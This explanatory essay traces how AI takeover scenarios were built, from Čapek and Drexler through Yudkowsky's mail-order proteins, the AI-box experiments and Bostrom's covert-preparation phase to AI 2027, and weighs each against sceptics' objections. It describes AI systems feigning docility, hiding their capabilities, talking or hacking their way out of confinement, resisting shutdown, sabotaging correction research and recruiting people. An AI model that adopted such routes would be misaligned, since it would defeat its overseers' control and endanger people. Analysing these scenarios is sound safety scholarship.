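# How AI takeover scenarios moved from nanotechnology to persuasion and cyberattack

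## What does an AI takeover story have to explain?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive power over the world. Fiction writers have used the idea since at least 1920, when Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in *R.U.R.*, a play about manufactured workers who revolt. Researchers and governments now discuss it as a possible result of real AI development, usually under the name "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped prepare, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system could meet that definition without ruling anything, so a takeover is an extreme case. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely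 enough to deserve attention, given how severe the outcome could be.

A takeover requires a motive as well as a method. The usual account of the motive begins with the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what one wants. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise the rest of the argument: a system that keeps running and has more resources is better placed to reach almost any goal, so a capable system with a mistaken goal would tend to resist shutdown and gather resources. Whether real systems will behave like this is disputed, but a takeover scenario assumes the motive and describes the concrete steps by which an AI could gain power.

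### Language models and AI agents

Most recent scenarios start from large language models, which are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. Developers adjust these settings through training instead of writing rules by hand. They first train the model to predict text. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives the words "Pleased to meet" and outputs "you". Training on roughly an internet's worth of text gives the model a great deal of knowledge, and further training makes it follow instructions. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so nobody can read through the program to check what it will do in a new situation.

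An AI agent is such a model together with software that lets it act, for example by giving it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. It can plan, try something, look at the result and try again, with much less supervision than a chatbot needs. An agent with a browser and a payment card can rent a server itself, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it.

### Why people write takeover scenarios

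Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP, that many people talked about "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. A written scenario gives readers something definite to dispute. It can be a forecast, an illustration, or a proof that at least one route to takeover exists, and a fair criticism of one use may not apply to another.

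*AI 2027* is a forecast that follows a fictional American company month by month as it develops AI that surpasses people at every mental task. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. Its authors say their goal is predictive accuracy, and they compare the exercise to US military war games about a conflict over Taiwan. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also argue that definite predictions let others judge, years later, who was right. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Jasmine Sun in an interview that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to work out what would happen.

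A detailed forecast is unlikely to come true in full, even if each step is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Lifland accepts this. He recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%, and said the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Leaving out everything unlikely does not solve the problem. In his example, a very strange event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always picks the most likely course will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. The fair test of such a forecast is therefore its general shape and its main dates. The authors have already revised the dates. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely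 year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

An illustration only has to show how an abstract argument would play out in a world with companies, governments and power stations. Lifland said that readers find a scenario more pressing or real than an argument, and are more likely to finish it. If a critic shows that a particular company would never behave as described, the writer can change the company, as long as the mechanism still works. The risk is that a vivid story may make readers more confident in the conclusion without giving them any new reason to believe it.

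A takeover story can serve as an existence proof. One workable route, even an improbable one, refutes the claim that software has no way to overpower humanity. The early story in which an AI orders proteins by mail to start building molecular machines is easiest to defend as a proof of this kind. But each step must meet a higher standard than in an illustration, because a single impossible step breaks the proof, and the author can't claim only that something similar could happen. If one route fails, another might still work.

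### The five steps

A full scenario has to explain how a program on a company's computers gains lasting power over the world. That explanation has five steps.

- A foothold is a place to run that the developer does not control. The everyday equivalent is an employee who sends files to a private account before leaving a job: the employer can lock the office, but the files are already somewhere else. In *AI 2027* the company's safety team finds that one of its models could probably break into other servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection.
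- Resources are money and computing power. A freelancer who has never met a client can earn a fee online and spend it on rented computers the same afternoon, and none of the parties needs to see a face.
- Physical work covers everything that somebody or something has to lift, build, mix or carry. People already arrange this through a screen when they order a wardrobe and book a stranger to assemble it.
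- A way past human resistance is necessary because people notice things and react. A bank that sees a strange payment will freeze the card. A fraudster gets round this by persuading the customer to tell the bank that the payment is genuine.
- Upkeep without people means keeping the power plants and chip factories running when no human workers are available. An empty holiday house is a small version of the problem. The refrigerator hums along until a fuse trips, and then nobody is there to reset it.

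The steps need not come in this order, and a scenario can meet some of them in surprising ways. For example, an AI can gain a foothold without escaping its developer's computers. Lifland argued to Filan that an AI that escaped onto the internet would find little computing power there, since the leading companies hold most of the specialised chips, and that the more it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice. The AI in *AI 2027* therefore stays on the company's machines and sabotages the research that would have corrected it. The developer still owns the building and the hardware but no longer controls what runs on them.

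In conversation, sceptics most often raise the question of human resistance. Swoboda and colleagues quote Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. A scenario has to explain why people don't notice, why they notice but fail to act, or why switching the systems off has become too damaging. *AI 2027* relies heavily on the last explanation. Its governments and companies depend on the systems and fear falling behind a rival country that keeps using them.

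### Extinction and disempowerment

Scenarios also differ in how they end. Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of control over their future, whether or not they are killed. Extinction is the narrower outcome in which everyone dies. Swoboda and colleagues note that the philosopher Toby Ord also counts permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as existential risks, but they propose using the term mainly for extinction, since most of the current debate is about that. This simplifies the argument, but it excludes a world in which AI systems rule over billions of living people, which would plainly be a takeover.

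Mass death can also occur without a takeover. In a sceptical 2023 magazine essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that a flawed and not very intelligent program inside a nuclear launch system could kill millions. No AI system would need to hold power afterwards, or even to keep working.

A story that ends in extinction needs a means of killing that reaches everyone, including people on remote islands and in sealed bunkers. If AI systems are to hold power afterwards, they also need machines that can do all the work they depend on, and they need them before the last people die. This explains why, in *AI 2027*, AI far beyond human ability arrives at the end of 2027 but the killing doesn't start until 2030. In between, as Lifland described it to Filan, the AI systems first direct people to build things, then robots build factories that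 make more robots, until the systems have a base that can run without human help.

A disempowerment story doesn't need most of that. People can keep repairing the turbines and staffing the chip factories, as long as they no longer decide what these are used for. Making the arrangement last is harder, because living people can change their minds, organise and sabotage equipment, and the AI systems must indefinitely prevent them from regaining control.

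Some writers who describe extinction don't think it is the more likely ending. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, while many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He reasoned that keeping people alive would only slightly slow the building programme of an AI that already controlled a robot economy.

### The physical-world objection

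Many sceptics accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that it could overpower humanity. The physical-world objection is that an AI confined to computers lacks the reach, the practical knowledge or the independence from people that a takeover requires. These three forms of the objection apply to different steps of a scenario. None applies much to gaining a foothold or acquiring money and computing power, which an AI could in principle do without leaving the network.

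The claim of no reach is that software cannot act physically. "AI cannot physically hunt us," Richards and colleagues write. They accept that an AI with autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, but governments would have to build such weapons first, and the public could object while they did so. They also consider that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it, and in response they recommend investing in defences against today's scams and phishing. That is sensible advice, but it concedes part of the claim, because an AI that can recruit people can act physically through them. The argument then depends on how well AI systems can persuade, deceive or pay people, which researchers can measure.

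The claim of "no practical knowledge" is that thinking cannot replace experiments and craft skill. Some facts are unknown because nobody has yet run the experiment, and intelligence does not make cells in a dish grow faster. Other knowledge is never written down, such as a baker's sense of how dough feels when it is ready. *No, AI does not pose an existential risk to humanity* (2023), a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, makes the related point that birds fly without any theory of aerodynamics. On this view, most of what makes a living thing competent lies outside conscious understanding, while "intelligence" usually refers to the conscious part, such as language, logic and science.

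Robotics researchers call a similar pattern Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at board games but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old child. He argued that evolution has refined sight and balance in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and so only seems harder. Language models partly fit this pattern. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggled to count the objects in a picture or reason about physical space.

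The paradox describes how machines have developed so far, and it need not hold in the future. Developers now also train general-purpose models to control robots. Richards and colleagues still expect robotics to lag, because software can be copied almost instantly and improved automatically, while a robot arm has to be manufactured. An AI's lack of practical knowledge matters most in takeover scenarios that depend on a new technology, and much less in those where the AI can hire people who already have the skill.

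The claim of no independence is that AI systems need people to keep their hardware running. Richards and colleagues list what would have to be automated before an AI could do without humans: mining, global shipping, the metals trade, power plant construction and maintenance, chip factories, data centres, internet cable laying, and all the logistics in between. They compare an AI's dependence on people to our dependence on oxygen-producing plants, and conclude that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, would want to preserve humanity. They add that fully automating the economy would be a long process, which people could stop at any point.

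Swoboda and colleagues restate this as an argument from checkpoints. A dangerous AI must pass several points, including its own construction, the automation of the economy and access to weapons, and people can intervene at each. They agree that choices made before such a system exists could prevent disaster. But they doubt that people could stop it at the later checkpoints, because a system better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets and turn public opinion in its favour. This is a good explanation of how an AI could get resources and, in part, how it could overcome resistance, but it doesn't explain how power stations would keep running. An AI that persuaded the engineers to keep working would still depend on them. That dependence could protect people from an AI that meant to outlive humanity, since it would have to replace the engineers first, but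 not from one that meant only to rule, which could leave them in their jobs.

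## How did the early stories get from a computer to physical power?

### Machines that already had bodies

The machines in the oldest takeover stories have bodies from the start, so they don't need a way to reach the physical world. The robots in *R.U.R.* are artificial people made of flesh-like material, and a factory on a remote island sells them as cheap workers. Customers put them to work in every trade, and governments arm them and send them to war. By the time they revolt, they do most of the world's labour and much of its fighting. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

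Čapek took upkeep more seriously than many later writers. His robots cannot reproduce, and the only written instructions for making more are burned before the final attack. The robots kill the people who understood the process, then beg Alquist to rediscover it, but he fails. They would have died out too, except that in the last scene two of them happen to fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

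Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, presented the robot revolt as a prediction in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that people rule over other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines that became more intelligent than people would rule over people. The machines would get their physical power from the armed forces. Automated weapons react faster than soldiers and spare soldiers' lives, so every army has a reason to buy more of them and leave more decisions to them. An army that waited for a human to make each decision would lose to one that didn't. The machines would therefore already control the weapons if they later turned on their owners.

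The point about competition between armies is still serious, and *AI 2027* relies on a version of it. But as an account of takeover, it requires people to build the robot army first, over many years and at public expense. Richards and colleagues' reply, that the public could object while governments built such weapons, applies directly to this story. The army would also need robots that could repair and supply one another, which did not exist in 1997.

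### Machines that copy themselves

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, supplied the idea that let later writers imagine an AI gaining physical power without an army. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would hold reactive molecules and bond them together in chosen places. Molecular nanotechnology is the general name for such proposals, in which machines build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules exactly. The copying mattered most for the takeover stories. Whether anyone could make such machines is still in dispute.

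*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, reproduces Drexler's estimate of how fast a machine might copy itself. He added up the machine's parts, including a simple computer to run it, and got fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. A machine that places a million atoms per second would need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to build its own copy, which is about as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions.

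Each copy can start building as soon as it is finished, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. After *t* seconds there are

N = 2^(t / 1,000)

machines. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, which gives about 69 billion machines. That sounds like a great many, but if they consist mostly of carbon, each weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and all 69 billion together weigh little more than a milligram. The surprising part comes afterwards. The total passes one kilogram after 56 doublings, or about 15 and a half hours, and one tonne less than three hours later. After 138 doublings, on the second day, it would exceed the mass of the Earth.

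It could not do so, because the machines would run out of raw material and energy long before that, as Drexler pointed out. But a machine that worked at the same speed, a million atoms per second, and could not copy itself would take more than a trillion years to put in place the roughly 5 × 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram of carbon. Molecular machines are useless for building anything large unless there are enormous numbers of them, and copying is the obvious way to get enormous numbers from one. Replication therefore seemed decisive, since whoever made the first working machine would have almost everything else within days, without owning a factory or hiring anybody.

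Drexler also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this the gray goo problem. An article in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to promote and examine nanotechnology, describes it as perhaps the earliest-recognised and best-known danger of the technology. The article proposes the more exact name "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment. Gray goo could begin with a mistake in a laboratory, without any intelligence or motive behind it.

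Drexler told *Nature* in 2004 that he wished he had never used the phrase "grey goo". That June, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as a scientific answer to an overactive fear. According to another announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), large-scale molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines, and engineers could make it inherently safe. The same announcement acknowledged that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators in theory.

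That is a good reason to worry less about an accident, since sensible engineers would have no use for a machine that can survive in the wild. It is much less reassuring if an AI wants such a machine. The case that mattered for takeover stories was deliberate misuse, which one writer was already working on by 2004.

### Proteins by courier

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described a hostile AI using Drexler's machines in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He finished a draft in August 2006, and it appeared in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

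His argument begins with speed. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times per second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. He reasoned that physics does not rule out a brain that computes a million times faster than ours. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and a thousand years of thinking in about eight and a half hours.

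Yudkowsky then answered an early form of the physical-world objection, which held that an AI is no great threat because, however fast it thinks, it has to wait for human hands to carry out its orders. He imagined a whole human civilisation locked in a box, able to act on the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people inside would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms. He argued that a fast AI would be in the same position, and that molecular machines would be its natural goal. In 1992 Drexler had analysed designs for such machines that would perform more than a million operations per second, and the atoms they need are available everywhere.

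Yudkowsky's "imaginable fast pathway" to those machines has five stages, and each one depends on something that he assumed.

1. The AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to write DNA sequences whose proteins will do particular jobs together. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. The assumption is that a computer can get this right by calculation, with little or no laboratory work of its own.
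2. The AI emails the sequences to commercial laboratories that make such material to order and send it by courier. For this it needs an internet connection, some money and a supplier that fills the order without finding out what it is for.
3. The AI finds somebody online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the contents of the vials. One such person is enough, out of everyone on the internet, but that person has to follow the instructions properly and not tell anyone who would interfere.
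4. The mixture forms a very crude molecular machine that accepts instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker. Here he assumed that the thing works, and that the AI can tell whether it is working.
5. The crude machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. This requires that such a sequence exists and that each machine in it is good enough to make the next.

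The steps that involve other people are the most ordinary. Many laboratories already offered the service when he wrote, some promising delivery within 72 hours, and every day people are paid to run odd errands for strangers or tricked into it. The story's plausibility depends mostly on the chemistry at the beginning and the end.

Yudkowsky thought the whole sequence might take about a week. If each delivery took three days, the AI could place at most two orders in that time, so almost everything would have to work the first time. A human laboratory would have no chance of inventing a new kind of machine in two attempts. Yudkowsky would reply that an AI running at a millionfold speed would have some 19,500 years to think during that week. The scenario therefore depends on whether enough thinking can replace trial and error. Anyone who holds the second form of the physical-world objection,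 that an AI would lack practical knowledge, will say it can't, because some quantities have to be measured no matter how long the AI thinks about them.

### Why not simply get rich?

An AI that could do all this could presumably also make a fortune on the stock market, but Yudkowsky considered that idea and put it aside. He wrote that people who imagine a powerful AI often start from the differences between one person and another, so they picture a genius who patents inventions, publishes brilliant papers, makes money on the market or leads a political bloc. If that were all, a hostile AI would be little worse than a hostile human genius. He suspected that this picture was popular because it makes for good stories, in which the enemy is strong enough to frighten the heroes but weak enough to lose in the end. He saw no reason why AI should improve up to the level of a human genius and then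 stop.

His other reason was that an AI working through banks, companies and governments has to move at the speed of meetings and paperwork, and people can see some of what it does and respond. Yudkowsky's AI instead seeks "rapid infrastructure", his term for a means of acting on the world at large scale and at its own speed. Once it has that, he wrote, it "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". People have no time to resist, and they die almost incidentally, because the AI has another use for the atoms in their bodies.

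By the same reasoning, a small lead could be decisive. In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days ahead of its nearest rival and reaches nanotechnology six hours ahead, which could be enough time to disable the rival's research. Six hours would hardly matter if the two were competing for customers or votes.

The nanotechnology let the AI act in the physical world, removed the need to win anybody over, and built whatever the AI would need to keep itself running. But nearly everything in the story after the vials were mixed depended on this one disputed technology.

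### What the story was for

Yudkowsky did not present the five stages as a forecast. He opened that part of the chapter by warning that every added detail makes a story less probable, even though readers often find the detailed version more convincing. After describing the route, he said it was "strictly something I am thinking of", and that with 19,500 years to work on the problem he might think of a better one. He suggested that there might be a faster courier, or that existing technologies might combine with simple proteins in an unforeseen way, but said he did not know because he was not that smart.

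More generally, Yudkowsky expected a capable AI to treat the physical world as a hacker treats a computer, and to choose another path whenever one was blocked. A hacker rarely finds one flaw that opens everything, so he combines several small weaknesses until he has root access, which means complete control of the machine.

The scenario therefore serves as proof that at least one route exists, while leaving room for others. If a chemist shows that the fourth stage fails, Yudkowsky can answer that he never depended on it, since something cleverer than he is would find another way. That answer is reasonable up to a point, because a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to name the moves. But the chess player knows that winning moves exist, because the rules are fixed and other people have lost that way before. Nobody has seen a mind turn an email account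 into control of the planet, and if every route anyone writes down contains an impossible stage, that should count as evidence that such routes are rare.

### Diamondoid bacteria

Fourteen years later, Yudkowsky told the story again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) As before, the AI gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company, and bribes or persuades a person to mix the proteins that come back. He now specifies that this person doesn't know an AI is involved. The mixture becomes a small first factory, which builds the real machines.

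The ending is far more specific than in 2008. The machines are "diamondoid bacteria", meaning they are made of stiff, diamond-like carbon structures. They run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They drift around the world on high-altitude winds, enter people's bodies unnoticed, and kill everyone at the same moment.

Each of these details answers a possible objection. The machines use sunlight and air, so the AI doesn't need people to run mines, power stations or supply lines. They spread before they strike, which lets them reach remote islands that a war would miss. They then strike all at once, so nobody is left to fight back or switch off a data centre. The 2008 chapter left out most of these details, and its victims died as a side effect of the AI's building work rather than in a planned attack, as they do in the later version.

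Yudkowsky also changed the status of the story by calling it his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. A lower bound is the least that something can do. He had explained the idea in the 2008 chapter with the example of a bridge. An engineer can promise that the bridge will hold vehicles of at least 30 tons without knowing the exact load at which it would collapse. On this reading, a real superintelligence might use a method we can't imagine, but it could do at least as well as the diamondoid bacteria, which would be enough to kill us.

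This is a bolder claim than the one he made in 2008, because a lower bound is meant to be certain to work, while an imaginable path may be blocked. Yudkowsky based his confidence on what he called "pretty detailed analysis" of what nanotechnology could physically achieve. But in the passage about the bridge, he had also said that a rigorous promise of "at least 30 tons" may take much the same theoretical understanding as an exact calculation. Engineers can make that promise because they have built and tested many bridges, but nobody has built a diamondoid bacterium.

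When he first told the story, he recalled, critics had asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He said he heard this less after AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements could. The critics who had thought the problem too hard for any computer were wrong. But the first stage of his scenario requires inventing a set of new proteins that assemble themselves into a working machine, which is more than predicting the shape of a given protein. The later stages of the scenario are as uncertain as they were before AlphaFold 2.

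Developers train AI systems by letting them fail many times, but elsewhere in the list he acknowledged that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much. An AI that could build it would have to apply abilities it had learned on other problems. He meant this as a warning about safety, because it would make the system's behaviour hard to test in advance. It also shows how capable the AI in the scenario would have to be.

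### Talking a way out of the box

The five stages assume that the AI can send email. Around 2000, some people who worried about advanced AI proposed to prevent this by keeping the program on a sealed computer, with a single text connection to its makers, until everyone was satisfied that it was safe. Yudkowsky thought that the makers would be the weak point, because a mind much cleverer than ours would talk them into letting it out.

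Some of Yudkowsky's correspondents said that nothing anyone typed could make them let an AI out of its box, so he offered to test it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, announced the first two tests to a mailing list. He played the AI in a private online chat, with Nathan Russell as the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. The gatekeeper had to talk to him for at least two hours and could keep him in the box just by refusing to let him out. If the gatekeeper never let him out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first test and $20 in the second.

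Both of them let him out. Hal Finney, another member of the list, wrote that he would never have believed people with a firm commitment could change their minds in just two hours. Yudkowsky (2002) corrected him, saying that McFadzean had taken about four hours.

After the second test, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules he said he had followed in both. He could not offer the gatekeeper real money or any other reward outside the game. The gatekeeper had to decide, knowingly and willingly, to release the AI. It did not count if Yudkowsky tricked him into typing the wrong words, or persuaded him to accept a dangerous blueprint or allow a limited internet connection. Some other rules helped the AI's side. The gatekeeper could not walk away early, and the AI player decided how any test inside the game turned out. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could hand one over and say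 that it worked.

Nobody outside the chats knows what Yudkowsky said, because both sides agreed to reveal only the result. When a reader asked for the transcripts, he refused. He explained that people who read them would say they would never have fallen for it, and that secrecy made this harder to say. He also didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". He later applied the same comparison with computer security to the physical world, picturing it, like people, as a system that looks secure but that somebody who understands it well enough can break into.

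The experiments are thin evidence, and Yudkowsky called them "strictly anecdotal". The two volunteers had a few dollars at stake and were playing a game with someone who interested them, which is not much like being an engineer guarding a dangerous machine. He later reported playing three more games for much larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two. The games show that a skilled human can sometimes do what several confident people had called impossible. Their secrecy kept readers from dismissing the result, but it also kept them from learning how often this would work or which arguments succeeded.

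The vial scenario, though, requires less persuasion than the experiments test. A gatekeeper knows that he is talking to a possibly dangerous AI, has promised not to release it and has nothing else to think about. The person who mixes the vials knows only that a stranger has given him an odd job, perhaps with a plausible story to explain it. To get him to do it, the AI that kills everyone in *AGI Ruin* needs no more persuasive skill than an ordinary swindler has. Yudkowsky's rules mention that a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone if security were lax enough, but the test excludes that case unless the players agree on it in advance.

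The early stories therefore included persuasion and breaking into computers from the start. In his chapter, Yudkowsky complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of chess and mathematics and forget that an AI might also be extraordinarily persuasive. He also sketched a case in which the first powerful AI takes over the internet's computers, then holds back all its rivals through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or social manipulation. The later list includes an AI that can treat people as "manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to them, and another that breaks into enough machines to build something smarter than itself.

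But in the story he told at length, deceiving people is a small, early step. The gatekeeper opens the box and the stranger mixes the vials, perhaps in a single afternoon. Once the machines start to copy themselves, the AI no longer needs human cooperation, so it does not have to keep anyone's trust for a year, run a company, or win an election.

### Six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had co-edited the 2008 volume, developed the idea most systematically in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked which abilities would most help an AI gain power, rather than starting from one route. He listed six, and said that a system that excelled enough at one of them had the corresponding "superpower".

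| Superpower | What the AI does extremely well | How it helps in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and programming | The AI makes itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting | It reaches distant goals against clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | It recruits helpers, talks its way past gatekeepers and sways governments |
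| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | It escapes confinement, steals money and computing power, and seizes infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Designing new technology, such as nanotechnology | It creates weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | It earns money to buy influence, services and hardware |

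Half of this list would fit into a scenario written today. Bostrom thought an AI with the first superpower could use it to acquire the other five, so a system that began as a very good AI researcher could become a very good hacker, diplomat and weapons designer. That belief shapes the scenario that follows, which he divided into four phases.

In the first phase, "pre-criticality", human researchers do most of the work of improving the AI, but it takes over more of that work as it gets better. The second phase, recursive self-improvement, begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its makers are. Each improvement helps it make the next one, so its intelligence rises rapidly, and by the end of this phase it has all six superpowers.

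The third phase is covert preparation. The AI makes a long-term plan and hides what it can do, perhaps by pretending to be cooperative and docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it to the internet, as in Yudkowsky's experiments, or hacks its way out. It can then spread to other machines and earn or steal money. To act outside the network, it might take control of robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to do physical tasks for it, or pay for what it needs. To illustrate, Bostrom retold Yudkowsky's story of the DNA ordered by mail.

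This is the part of the scenario that most resembles recent ones. The AI uses persuasion, hacking and money to gain a foothold, acquire resources and get the first physical work done. Each of these methods is a separate reply to sceptics who say that software can't act on the physical world, and none requires a new technology.

The fourth phase, overt implementation, starts when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It may begin with a strike that wipes out humanity, using a weapon that the AI invented and put in place during the third phase. Bostrom's main example was again a self-replicating weapon. He observed that the AI would need only a microscopic amount at first, because the weapon copies itself, as in the doubling calculation from 1986. The copies could then spread around the world too thinly for anyone to detect before they act. The AI could hide a single replicator far more easily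 than a stockpile of ordinary weapons large enough to kill everyone.

Bostrom also allowed for an indirect ending, in which an AI that no longer sees people as a threat doesn't attack them. It covers the planet with its own factories and power plants, and humanity dies out the way an animal species does when builders clear its forest.

The four phases fill in more of the five steps than Yudkowsky's version did, particularly the long period of concealment, but they have the same weak point. The phases follow one another smoothly because the second gives the AI every ability it will need later, including the ability to invent weapons that no human laboratory could. An AI that became brilliant at persuasion and hacking but remained a mediocre inventor could reach the third phase, with money, stolen computers and human helpers, but would have no weapon to begin the fourth.

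Bostrom briefly mentioned that a superintelligence might also gain power without building its own tools, by hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets, distorting the information people receive, or taking over existing weapons. But he noted that these routes might be needlessly slow for a machine that could build its own tools at molecular speed. Yudkowsky had expressed the same reservation about blackmail and economic pressure.

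## Could an AI invent molecular nanotechnology quickly enough?

Yudkowsky's scenario begins with proteins and ends with machines made of a diamond-like material. Proteins work, since every cell depends on them, but nobody has built a diamondoid machine of any kind. Whether such machines are possible is a separate question from whether an AI could invent them in weeks with a few vials and a hired helper.

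### Soft machines and stiff ones

A ribosome is a molecular machine that reads a genetic instruction and joins small molecules, one after another, into a protein. A bacterium uses thousands of ribosomes to make a copy of itself, so the laws of physics clearly allow molecular machinery that copies itself. But a cell's machines are soft and work in water. Molecules jostle at random until the right one drifts into place, and the protein bends as it binds that molecule.

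Building diamondoid machines would require mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting atoms. A tool carries one or two atoms on its tip, presses them against a chosen spot and pulls away, leaving them behind. The atoms must be highly reactive to bond to the surface, so they will also bond to water, air or a neighbouring tool. Researchers therefore work in a vacuum, with tools they can aim to within less than the width of an atom.

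Yudkowsky describes five stages in which each machine builds a better one. At some point between the beaker and the diamondoid bacteria, a soft machine working in water would have to build a stiff one whose tools need a vacuum. He does not explain how it would do this.

### What laboratories had achieved by 2023

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler's work, started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to place single atoms, then build complicated structures, then run huge numbers of tools in parallel, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

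In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale reviewed the project's publications and found only theory and simulation. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded easily to the diamond but tended to come off again when the tool pulled away, because tearing it off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. A tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. In a later paper's more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked every time, but only an experiment could show which result was right.

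The project had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. He had published a detailed critique of the idea in 2004 and joined after corresponding with Freitas. Moriarty said his group spent ten months on diamond, starting in 2008, and got only a few blurred images of its surface. A microscope tip that loses its shape on silicon can often be repaired by pressing it gently into the silicon, but on diamond the researchers had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon and used mechanical force to flip atoms between two positions, but did not place any atoms.

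Moriarty said that "we are a long, long, loooong way" from diamondoid bacteria. He said nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. The physicist guessed that a self-copying nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it ever came. Earlier guesses had been far too optimistic. In the mid-1990s Drexler suggested about 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the technology by 2010.

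The 60-year figure is also a guess, and it partly reflects how few people were trying. The field had one experimental team, which gave up on diamond within a year, so its progress is little evidence of how fast a well-funded effort could go.

### The first carbon atoms in place

A better-funded effort has since produced results. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a new way to use a scanning tunneling microscope, which normally maps the atoms on a surface by moving a sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current. The exact arrangement of atoms at the end of an ordinary tip is hard to control. The inverted version uses molecules of a known design as the tips. These stand upright on a surface, and building takes place on a flat silicon chip above them. The first demonstration removed hydrogen atoms from the chip.

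In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then used the method to add carbon. They work at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, and their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle. Each tool is a small cage of atoms on three legs. A germanium atom at the top holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot, remove the iodine, line up the tool and turn off the voltage. They then bring the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a new image after each step, until the image shows a change in the tool. When they pull back, the germanium releases the carbon pair, which stays on the chip.

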